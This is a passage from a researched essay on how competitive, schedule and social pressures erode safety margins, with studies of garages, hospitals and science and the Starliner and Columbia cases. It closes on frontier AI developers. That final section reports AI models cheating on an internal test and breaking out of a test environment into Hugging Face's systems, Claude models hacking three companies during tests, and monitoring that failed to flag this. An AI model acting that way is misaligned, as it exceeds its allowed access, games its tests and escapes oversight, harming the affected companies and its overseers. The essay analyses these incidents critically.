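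In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 garages. Each extra garage within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points in the simplest comparison, and by 0.09 after the researchers adjusted for the neighbourhood and for each car's make, model, age and mileage. About 7 per cent of cars failed, so each extra rival led garages to pass roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

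Pass rates might be higher where there are more garages because people there look after their cars better, or because garages learn tricks from their neighbours. To check this, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a city police force. These garages had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.

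A change in the testing rules made cheating harder with cars built after 2000. A mechanic can erase a car's record of faults just before a test, but this also resets some of the car's self-checks, which it completes only after more driving. Older cars could pass with two self-checks incomplete, while newer cars could have only one. An extra rival garage raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and had almost no effect for the newer ones. It also had no clear effect for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. Differences between neighbourhoods can't easily explain this pattern, so the study is good evidence that competition itself caused the leniency.

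The effect was much larger in Chile, where about half of local markets had only one testing firm. The government decides when another may enter, and between 2015 and 2024 it added competitors in 13 markets. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) tracked the same cars at the same stations before and after a competitor arrived. The pass rate at existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points for the full inspection, which covers exhaust and safety. For the exhaust test alone, it rose from about 90 to 95 per cent, so stations rejected about half as many cars. The estimates were smaller and less precise without a separate long-term trend for each station.

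Most of the increase came when a market went from one firm to two. Once a market has several firms, most of them may already be lenient, so adding another makes little difference. That would explain the small effect in New York. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, they found virtually no effect.

Carmakers may respond in the same way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that compared cars' actual emissions with the competition each model faced, and found more cheating where competition was fiercer.

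### Scientists racing to publish first

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each shape fits the experimental data. These scores let Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measure the quality of the work separately from the importance of the topic.

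Researchers predicted how often other scientists would cite each protein structure, using facts known before the project began, such as how many earlier papers had discussed the protein. They compared promising projects, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th. Promising projects were about 60 per cent more likely to have two teams racing to finish first. Teams completed them more than two months sooner, and the quality of the resulting structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

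Adjusting for the size and complexity of proteins, which might make promising ones harder to work on, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. The same senior scientist also tended to do worse work on promising projects than on unpromising ones. For a stronger test, Hill and Stein compared other scientists with publicly funded groups whose job was to map as many proteins as possible. These groups published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other scientists, so they had less reason to race. The quality of their work also fell as projects became more promising, but less steeply. If difficulty affects both groups equally, the difference between the two slopes is the effect of competition. By that measure, competition made teams finish promising projects four months sooner and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

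In a survey of scientists from several fields, Hill and Stein also randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Scientists who thought the project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. This tests the effect of competition directly, but only on what people say they would do.

Later teams made up most of the lost quality by repeating experiments, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Scientists can redo a poor protein structure, but people who run refineries and airliners can't fix their mistakes that way. Scientists might also rush less if a mistake could kill somebody.

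### English hospitals with more rivals

Until 2006, local health bodies in England chose hospitals for their patients and bargained over prices, waiting times and patient numbers. From January 2006, family doctors had to offer each patient a choice of five providers, with information about quality and waiting times. The government also set a fixed price for almost every treatment, so a hospital could earn more only by attracting more patients.

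The new rules covered the whole country, but a hospital with no others nearby still faced little competition. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011), in *Death by Market Power*, compared how results changed at hospitals with many rivals and hospitals with few. Before the reform, heart-attack patients were more likely to die in areas with more competition. Afterwards they were less likely to die there, and deaths from all causes followed the same pattern. Patients in the more competitive areas also had shorter stays, and their treatment cost no more.

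Comparing changes removes the effect of any permanent difference between the two kinds of hospital, so this is strong evidence that competition can save lives. But hospitals with many neighbours are mostly in cities, and they may have improved in those years for some other reason. People having a heart attack also seldom choose their hospital, so competition could have saved them only if hospitals trying to attract other patients improved their care in general.

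American studies are less consistent. In the review by Gaynor and colleagues, most found that competition at fixed prices reduced deaths among older patients in the federal Medicare programme. But a study of the Los Angeles area found more deaths from heart attacks and pneumonia where hospitals had more rivals, and another study found no effect. Where hospitals negotiate their prices, there is no general prediction from economic theory, and the results of studies conflict.

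Fixed prices can't fully explain the English result, because New York's garages had them too. When companies can't compete on price, they compete on whatever else their customers notice, which was better care in England and an easy pass in New York.

### Airlines and banks

American airlines have competed on price since 1978, when Congress began to end federal control of fares and routes. The accident rate continued to fall, even though passengers can't inspect an engine before choosing a fare. Aircraft and navigation were improving at the same time, and the Federal Aviation Administration still enforced its safety rules. Competition therefore probably didn't make flying much more dangerous, but the general improvement could hide a smaller increase in danger.

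The link between low profit margins and airline accidents, mentioned earlier, comes from a 1990 study by the economist Nancy Rose of 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986, and was found particularly among small airlines. Competition may therefore threaten safety at airlines whose profits it reduces, even while flying as a whole becomes safer. However, Rose measured profits rather than competition, and an airline can also lose money because of a recession or a rise in fuel prices.

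Economists have studied the question most often in banking, where the safety margin is the bank's own capital, the amount it can lose and still repay depositors. A bank with many rivals expects smaller future profits, so it has less to lose and may take more risks. But a bank with few rivals can charge borrowers high interest, which may push them into riskier ventures. Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek's *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (2016) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little relationship on average between competition and stability. An average near zero could mean that competition has no effect, or that it makes some banks safer and others riskier.

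### A two-player AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a race game for money to test how they behave. Each online participant played a company competing with one other for "technological supremacy". In each round, as in the researchers' model, players chose Safe to move one step or Unsafe to move one and a half, and then saw each other's choice. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

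Players also earned points in each round. They got 1 each if both played safe and 2 each if both played unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

As in the model, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk of losing everything, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk, and losers faced none.

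Before collecting data, the researchers registered their predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-toss gambles, would predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held among the 338 participants in the main analysis. Both groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, and choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play.

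The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. This was significantly higher than in the other two groups in a simple comparison, but not in the main analysis. The groups also played at different times and differed in makeup. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group, but only 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. Even the higher rate of Unsafe choices may therefore have had little to do with risk.

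The rules of the game may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. The table shows what a player would earn on average in a nine-round race against somebody who always played Safe:

| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe every round | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Unsafe every round | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single unsafe move was enough to win the race by half a step. Even in the 90 per cent group, making one unsafe move in nine carried only a 10 per cent risk of losing everything. A real rival might have responded with an unsafe move, but nobody knew which round would be the last. Every group therefore had a strong reason to take some risk, and the maximum risk mattered mainly to people who took risks nearly all the time.

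### Did players copy their rivals?

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. Such exploratory findings need more caution than registered ones, because researchers who search widely are likely to find some patterns that arose by chance.

People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, and this was the clearest pattern. In the main analysis, a rival's unsafe move roughly doubled the odds, which would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about two in three. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). That analysis may understate the effect, since some pairs may have been riskier because the two players copied each other.

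The evidence about players' position in the race is weaker, and the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, overstates it. In the fullest analysis, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but only when both players had just played Safe. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out each player's opening move. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

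Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so the results can't show whether competition made people act less safely. Testing that would require another group to play the same game alone. Unsafe moves also earned more in every round, so people might have chosen them often even without a rival.

Companies also differ from these players in that their managers seldom know the exact risk, their engineers may object, and an accident may hurt people who never agreed to take part. A person who will gamble with £2 might be more careful with other people's lives, or less careful if others bear the loss. The experiment is most useful as a source of ideas to test on companies. If managers also copy what they see, making rivals' safety work public could spread shortcuts as well as good precautions.

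### When do rivals make each other more careful?

The Chilean inspections allow a comparison between harm to customers and harm to other people. When a competitor arrived, stations became more lenient about both exhaust and safety. Fine-particle pollution then rose by about 20 per cent, but the researchers found no increase in road accidents. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers notice bad brakes even if the car has passed inspection, and either repair them or drive more carefully. Drivers have much less reason to repair a dirty exhaust. The pollution estimate is imprecise and rests on only seven markets that gained a competitor, and accidents have so many causes that a small increase would be hard to detect. Still, this difference would be expected if customers protect themselves when inspections are lenient but other people are left unprotected.

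When the winner takes most of the prize, rivals should be less careful, because coming second is worth little. In contest experiments reviewed by Fernández Domingos and Han, people often took bigger risks when the winner got more of the prize or when they had a poor chance of winning. But rivals can rush even when the prize isn't all or nothing. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams who lost a race to publish a protein structure were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish at all, although they received less attention. Scientists still rushed their work. An English hospital that loses patients one year can try to win them back the next, so it has less reason to rush.

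Companies close to failure may also respond more strongly to rivals. In New York, 40 per cent of new garages stopped testing within a year. Each extra rival raised the pass rate at new garages by about 0.29 percentage points, four times as much as at established ones. New garages with no rivals nearby were stricter than established ones, so inexperience alone doesn't explain their leniency. Rose's finding about small, unprofitable airlines is consistent with this pattern.

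The conditions that seem to matter most are who bears the harm and whether customers can see it. Garages in New York and hospitals in England both competed at fixed prices, but patients wanted good care for themselves, while drivers wanted to pass the emissions test however much their cars polluted. This judgement rests on a few industries that differ in many other ways, because no study has varied the conditions one at a time.

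The right remedy also depends on what customers want. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each Chilean market to a single testing firm, which would still have to compete for the contract. Alternatively, the government could assign each driver to a station and charge those who want to switch. Either approach would make it harder for drivers to punish a strict inspector by going elsewhere. Restricting choice in this way would probably do harm in English hospitals, because patients' freedom to leave gave hospitals a reason to improve.

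## What happens when several pressures act at once?

Managers rarely face one pressure at a time, although researchers who study garages or hospitals try to isolate one. While Boeing was designing the 737 MAX, it was trying to match a rival's aircraft and hold down costs, and employees agreed to play down a new system. An organisation that copes with each pressure separately may still fail when they act together, so it matters whether their effects simply add up or make one another worse.

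### How one pressure leads to another

A rival may announce a product, leading managers to set a deadline to match it. Engineers then have less time to investigate an odd test result, so they suspect a problem but cannot confirm it. An engineer has to decide whether to raise that suspicion and hold up colleagues who have worked every weekend to meet a date their superior has promised. If the engineer keeps quiet out of loyalty or fear, managers never hear the warning that might have persuaded them to move the deadline. Usually nothing goes wrong, and managers can set a tighter deadline next time because the last one seemed safe.

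Each pressure in this sequence removes something that could have limited the damage from the others. Managers might have agreed to a delay if there had been no rival, and the engineer might have used another month to back the doubt with evidence, which is harder to ignore. Easing any one of the pressures might therefore be enough to prevent the accident.

Some pressures also work against each other. In Caskey and Ozel's study, strong unions seemed to offset some of the pressure to meet profit forecasts, and at Diablo Canyon, federal inspectors could resist the demand for output.

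This kind of protection can disappear quickly. Marais and Leveson's *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* describes how reports of near-collisions tripled when the Federal Aviation Administration promised not to prosecute pilots who reported them. After the agency withdrew the promise, reports fell to a sixth of that level. That would be about half the original number, perhaps because pilots had learned not to trust the agency.

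### Three checks that each miss one danger in ten

An invented example shows how pressures can combine. Three people check a design independently, and each misses 10 per cent of its dangers, so all three miss 1 danger in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If pressure on one check raises its misses to 40 per cent, all three miss 4 in 1,000. If separate pressures raise the misses on every check to 40 per cent, and the checks remain independent, all three miss 64 in 1,000.

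| Pressures | Dangers that all three checks miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One pressure, on one check | 4 |
| Two pressures, on different checks | 16 |
| Three pressures, one on each check | 64 |
| One pressure, on all three checks | 64 |

Each pressure on its own lets through 3 more dangers per 1,000. Adding the three effects to the original 1 would give a total of 10, less than a sixth of the true figure. The sum is too low because the other two checks catch nearly everything missed by a single weak check, but many more of those dangers get through when all three are weak.

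A single pressure can do as much damage as three if it weakens every check. For example, a team that is running late might shorten all three of its reviews. Counting the pressures can be misleading, because the damage in this example depends on how many checks they weaken.

Two pressures on the same check can have a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. If each pressure cuts the share of dangers the checker catches by a third, that share falls from 90 per cent to 60 and then to 40. Together, the three checks then miss 6 dangers per 1,000, whereas adding the separate effects would give 7. Even if the checker caught nothing, the figure would rise only to 10, because the other two checks would still work normally.

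A pressure that comes and goes is easy to underestimate. Suppose that all three checkers are rushed in the same one week in four, and that each misses 40 per cent of dangers in those weeks and 10 per cent in the others. An auditor who tested the checks over a whole year would find that each missed 17.5 per cent of dangers. Multiplying the three rates, the auditor would expect about 5 dangers in every 1,000 to get past all three checks, but nearly 17 would, because the checks are all weak in the same weeks.

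The checks may not be independent even in quiet weeks. If the second and third checkers simply trust the first, 100 of every 1,000 dangers get through without pressure, and 400 get through if the first checker is rushed.

By the same arithmetic, an offsetting pressure is most valuable when the other checks are weak. Suppose a regulator brings one check's misses back down to 10 per cent. This stops 3 dangers per 1,000 if the other two checks are sound, and 48 if both are weak.

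### Starliner, 2024

In June 2024 the NASA astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew to the International Space Station on the first crewed test of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and for a time it could not move forward. The crew and ground controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. NASA sent it home empty in September, and the astronauts returned in March 2025 on a capsule built by Boeing's competitor, SpaceX.

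NASA released a 312-page investigation report in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* says the investigators used 66 interviews to examine how people had made decisions.

The schedule put pressure on staff for years. Over a five-year period before the flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told staff in a letter that more than 30 scheduled launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (quoted in NASASpaceflight, 2026). The investigators wrote that being so close to launch for so long "dictated a restrictive risk reduction initiative" (quoted in SpaceQ, 2026). A nine-month repair doesn't fit into the schedule when the planned launch is less than six months away, even though the launch may end up slipping by years.

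Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier, uncrewed flights. Even before the first, in 2019, tests had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem.

The competitive pressure was unusual because it came from the customer. NASA had hired both Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 so that it could still reach the station if problems grounded one company's capsule. SpaceX began carrying crews in 2020, while Boeing fell years behind. NASA's wish to keep a second supplier gave managers a reason to accept more risk. NASA later acknowledged that it had let the aim of having two providers influence engineering and operational decisions, especially during and immediately after the flight.

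Staff also faced social pressure. Isaacman wrote that witnesses told the investigators that managers in the programme "could only succeed if Starliner launched". Some interviewees thought that leading figures at NASA and Boeing were lobbying for the capsule when they presented data, and one said that opposing them felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt that NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Lund had described the same reversal of the burden of proof after Challenger. People yelled in meetings, and staff outside the programme felt shut out of important decisions. The investigators found that crew safety was the main subject of discussion throughout, but Scientific American reports that some of these outsiders thought it was less central than it might have been.

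These pressures probably made one another worse once the capsule had docked. Engineers said they had too little time to analyse the data, but confusion and mistrust led people to spend time in every meeting. There was no published agenda, and any meeting might be the one that decided how the astronauts would come home.

Concern for the programme's reputation also delayed an outside investigation. NASA did not at first declare a mishap, although the flight's problems had cost about $200 million, a hundred times the threshold for its most serious category. Instead, the programme first investigated itself. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, said that an early declaration would have greatly improved communication about who had the authority to decide on the crew's return.

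NASA still chose the cautious option in the end, probably for two reasons. The astronauts were safe on the station, so a visit planned for 8 to 14 days could stretch to 93 while engineers ran tests, whereas Thiokol's engineers had a single evening. And although the wish to keep two providers had encouraged managers to take risks with Starliner, having SpaceX's capsule as well meant that NASA could reject Starliner without leaving the crew stranded.

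Starliner is useful evidence because nobody died. Investigators usually study such disputes only after a disaster, when the people who objected seem obviously right. Starliner landed safely, although a thruster failed during descent and left the capsule one failure away from a loss that would have killed a crew. But the investigators still chose a flight that had gone wrong, and they interviewed people who knew how it had ended. Interviews about a trouble-free flight might reveal just as many missed deadlines and angry meetings.

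Pressure is also only part of the explanation. The investigators named three root causes: NASA's hands-off oversight, weak systems engineering at Boeing, and a culture of wanting both providers to succeed. Only the culture is clearly a pressure. SpaceX worked for the same NASA programme and had completed 12 crewed missions by June 2026, according to the NASA inspector general's audit, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. The auditors thought NASA had accepted Boeing's unrealistic schedules because it was overconfident in a company with so much spaceflight experience.

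Boeing did not dispute the investigators' findings. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) prints Boeing's full statement, which thanked NASA for a thorough investigation. Boeing said it had made substantial progress on the technical problems, had "driven significant cultural changes across the team", and remained committed to NASA's plan for two providers.

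NASA had hoped to fly Starliner again, without a crew, as early as April 2026. According to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026), NASA announced in September that this flight might take place in December or January and that astronauts would return to the capsule by 2028. The delay suggests the schedule now matters less than it did. But NASA also announced plans to buy two more Starliner flights, three months after its auditors had criticised it for authorising Boeing flights too early.

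### Columbia, 2003

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes several earlier chances to recognise the danger, which different pressures had weakened.

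Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld write in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* that the shuttle budget lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power over a decade. Three ground camera sites were in a position to film the foam strike on Columbia, but one lost track of the shuttle, one had a badly maintained lens that was out of focus, and one showed only the top of the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board linked NASA's declining ability to film launches to cuts in the budget and the camera team.

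The space station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA had to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep its promises. In 2001 NASA set a deadline of 19 February 2004 for launching Node 2, an important section of the station. The date was realistic when NASA chose it, but NASA didn't move it as delays accumulated. By late summer 2002, meeting it would have required ten flights in less than 16 months. NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the deadline. In December managers expected to be one or two months late but kept the target, even though the schedule had no spare time left.

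In October 2002 foam from the same part of the tank had damaged a booster on another shuttle. When NASA had noticed foam missing from this spot before, it had recorded an anomaly, which engineers were supposed to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. This time managers assigned an "action" instead, and its due date slipped until after Columbia's flight. Recording an anomaly could have delayed the next mission, which had to bring home a station crew nearing their 180-day limit. A long enough delay would also have made NASA miss the Node 2 date. The board thought this schedule pressure appeared to have influenced the decision.

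Social pressure made it harder to object. Staff won praise for each spare day they found in the schedule, and nobody wanted to be the one to say that NASA could not meet the date. Engineers who examined the foam strike during Columbia's flight later told the board they had feared that colleagues and managers would ridicule them for disagreeing.

During the flight, NASA engineers and managers made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. The managers in charge declined to obtain any. They believed that foam could not seriously damage the shuttle and assumed that nobody could help the crew even if it did, so pictures would have seemed pointless. The board later described a rescue and a repair that might have worked.

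The launch film was poor, which made pictures from orbit more important. Engineers had none, so they estimated the damage with a formula tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam measured about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as much.

The schedule also influenced what managers asked about the strike. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, mostly wanted to know how it would affect the next launch. On 21 January she wrote "Rationale was lousy then and still is", referring to the argument that had cleared the shuttle to fly after October's foam loss. She and the head of the shuttle programme had both attended the meeting that accepted this argument, and neither had questioned it there.

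A safety panel might have questioned this, but the panel had gradually lost its independence. NASA set it up in 1981 with members from its safety organisations. By 2000, according to Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, shuttle programme representatives outnumbered the safety engineers and one of the representatives chaired the panel. The panel could also review only problems outside previous experience. Foam loss had become too familiar to qualify, so normalisation of deviance had prevented the panel from reviewing it.

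Unlike the three invented checks, these safeguards were not independent. The belief that foam was harmless influenced both the October decision and the refusal to obtain pictures. That belief was much older than the deadline, as NASA had been flying with foam damage since 1981. The deadline may explain why managers relaxed the rule in October 2002, but one decision is weak evidence of its influence. When the board asked about undue pressure to meet the date, senior managers said there was none, but many employees described it. The board believed the employees and concluded that the date had influenced many decisions in the months before Columbia's launch. It was more cautious about the two foam strikes, writing that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled them.

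In December 1988, less than three years after the Challenger disaster, debris struck the shuttle Atlantis during launch. The next day, mission controllers asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Scrutiny after Challenger may have offset the pressure to keep flying, but the comparison with Columbia is imperfect because Columbia carried no arm and would have been harder to inspect.

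The board concluded that small risks had added up until managers no longer knew the total. But if the risks weaken successive checks, their effects multiply, so managers who added them could badly underestimate the total even if they knew the size of each one.

### Why the danger can grow unnoticed

Pressures also change over the years. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, modelled how pressures fed back on one another at NASA. Their model includes the cycle already described, in which quiet years encourage further cuts to safety work, and a second in which meeting a launch target leads people to expect more launches, which increases the pressure to perform.

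Risk in the simulation rises and falls in cycles, and it increases unnoticed while the programme appears to be doing well. Dulac and colleagues concluded that an organisation should examine its safety most carefully when it seems highly successful. Managers are likely to find this hard, because a safety review seems least necessary after a run of successes.

Marais and Leveson explain that part of the reason is exponential growth. A process that feeds on itself takes the same time to double at every stage, so its growth is slow at first and may go unnoticed until it is too fast to control. If the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000 in the first year and doubles every year, the chance is only 0.3 per cent over the first five years but almost 10 per cent over the next five. After five years without a disaster, managers would have almost no sign that the risk was rising.

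Corrections can also come too late or go too far. Marais and Leveson compare this to steering a ship that responds slowly to its rudder. A helmsman who sees no response may turn the rudder further and send the ship toward the opposite bank. Similarly, managers who see no quick benefit from new safety rules may keep adding more until staff cannot follow them all.

Dulac and colleagues also built a larger model of the shuttle programme with nine linked parts, including the launch rate, the age of the shuttles and the skills of safety staff. When they simulated NASA handing more work to contractors, risk hardly changed until NASA could no longer oversee the contractors properly, and then it rose steeply. Deaths in German hospitals followed a similar pattern as wards filled up. But the hospital researchers found their threshold in patients' records, whereas the simulation's threshold follows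 from assumptions about how NASA works.

In another test, the researchers gave more power to safety officials who did not answer to the programme, and risk fell substantially. They assumed that reporting and safety reviews would also improve, so the result partly reflects that assumption. NASA was introducing such an authority at the time and asked them to help assess it. They listed about 250 things that could go wrong. The officials might, for instance, block safe decisions or take too long over them, and so lose the support they needed. An offsetting pressure can therefore weaken itself if people come to see it as an obstacle.

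### Is the combined effect larger than the sum?

Investigations and simulations do not measure whether pressures acting together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. The Starliner and Columbia investigators traced how pressures acted together, but they could not rerun either flight with one pressure removed. Simulations can be rerun, but they include only the effects that the modellers have assumed.

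Some of the statistical studies come closer, because they measured how one pressure changed the effect of another. In New York, extra rivals had a much larger effect on pass rates at new garages, many of which soon stopped testing, than at established ones. Steyrer and colleagues found that a stronger safety culture reduced the damage from production pressure. These results support the idea that pressures can strengthen or offset one another, but they cover only pairs of influences, and everyday lapses rather than disasters.

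Researchers also need to decide what "larger than the sum" means. In the example of the three checks, each pressure multiplies the number of missed dangers by four, regardless of the other pressures. Many standard statistical methods compare risks as ratios, so a study using one of them would find no interaction between the pressures. Yet 64 dangers per 1,000 would get through, compared with the 10 predicted by adding the separate effects. A study should therefore report the number of dangers missed as well as the ratios.

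An experiment could measure the combined effect directly. Researchers could give teams in a simulator designs with planted faults and have three people check each design. They could randomly vary whether the team had a tight deadline, whether it was competing with another team, and whether its leader had publicly backed the design. This would make eight groups, one for each combination of pressures. If each group's designs contained 300 faults and the invented figures were right, about 19 faults would get past all three checks in the group under every pressure, compared with three faults if the effects simply added up. The researchers could also see whether the checkers tended to miss the same faults.

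People in a simulator don't risk their careers, so such an experiment would probably understate the effects of loyalty and fear. A company could get closer to real conditions by planting harmless faults in its design reviews and comparing how many each reviewer catches in busy and quiet months.

Until somebody publishes such figures, the best reason to expect combined pressures to raise risk by more than the sum of their separate effects is that organisations rely on layers of checks. This reason is strong when each pressure weakens a different check, as partly happened with Columbia, and weak when they all act on the same one. The size of the effect in real organisations is much less certain, because it depends on how much the pressures weaken each check and how far the checks depend on one another.

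## Are AI developers cutting safety margins under pressure?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also rely on layers of checks. Before releasing a model, they test what it can do and compare the results with the thresholds in their frontier safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities require which safeguards. Their safety margin consists of the time allowed for testing, the strictness of the thresholds, the staff and computing power devoted to safety, and someone's authority to delay a release. This margin is harder to measure than the empty space in a petrol tank, because nobody knows how capable a model must be to cause a disaster.

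Most of the public evidence concerns two American companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude). Both have loosened written promises since 2025. But both paused or delayed some training in 2026, after their models broke into other companies' computer systems.

### Shorter tests and looser promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same month, OpenAI explained that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up, along with occasional deeper investigations.

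Quick tests aren't necessarily worse, since a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But OpenAI also acknowledged in the framework that a single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. Testers with less time will probably find less, which makes a dangerous model more likely to score below a threshold and not get the safeguards that go with it.

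A month earlier, Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, had accused the company of shifting the burden of proof. He thought a new OpenAI post on safety leaned toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). As written, the framework puts the burden on showing that dangerous models are safe enough. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold must have safeguards even during development. However, an internal safety group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject.

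OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. Its conditions are that it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The argument for this clause is sensible. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from an unprotected model, refusing to give the same help may prevent few attacks. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 60 per cent. Most attackers would use the rival's model, so OpenAI could drop to 65 per cent without adding much harm. But if the rival later improved to 90 per cent, attackers would move to OpenAI, and its weaker safeguards would then matter a great deal. The third condition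 keeps the two companies from endlessly undercutting each other, but it still lets the least careful developer determine how far others can lower their safeguards.

The framework improved in other ways. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, praised the framework for addressing models that misbehave when OpenAI uses them internally. But the critic thought the document was not much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

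Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic had promised in the first version, from 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" (Anthropic, 2026).

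Anthropic gave three reasons. First, tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models were available. Second, politicians had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards that the most capable models would need. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest standard of protection against theft by foreign states to be "currently not possible".

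This last reason is hard to reconcile with the original promise, which required a company to stop if it could not build the necessary safeguards. Anthropic treated the difficulty as grounds for rewriting the promise before it had to be kept. Rewriting it openly was more honest than defining the higher levels so loosely that Anthropic was bound to pass, an option it rejected as contrary to the spirit of the policy. But Anthropic still gave up a commitment that would have restrained it just when caution required the greatest sacrifice.

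In return, the company agreed to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to have outside experts review the reports in certain circumstances. It said its models did not yet require such a review. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post defending the revision, argues that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but not hard to change every policy. That seems right, and Anthropic had both good and bad reasons. It had learned that a test was ambiguous, which is a good reason to change how a policy uses the test. The disadvantage of acting alone is a bad reason to drop a promise to pause, because the promise was supposed to hold despite it.

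### Models that escaped from their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on an internal test. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing. Claude models also hacked three companies during Anthropic's tests, while running without the monitoring Anthropic uses on its public versions.

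Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that models inside the companies often had not been through much safety testing. Chan thought missing safeguards might have contributed to some of the incidents, but did not cite a specific case.

Developers have a good reason to switch some safeguards off during testing, because testers need to find the most dangerous things a model can do. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing a version that almost never refuses a request. But such a model is also among those that most need monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered all training and use of models with tools. Leaving this gap probably saved computing power, since OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses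 about 20 per cent as much as the monitored models do.

The incidents also show that keeping a model unreleased is weaker evidence of caution than it sounds. An unreleased model can't help the public build a weapon, but it can still break into somebody else's network.

### When the companies slowed down

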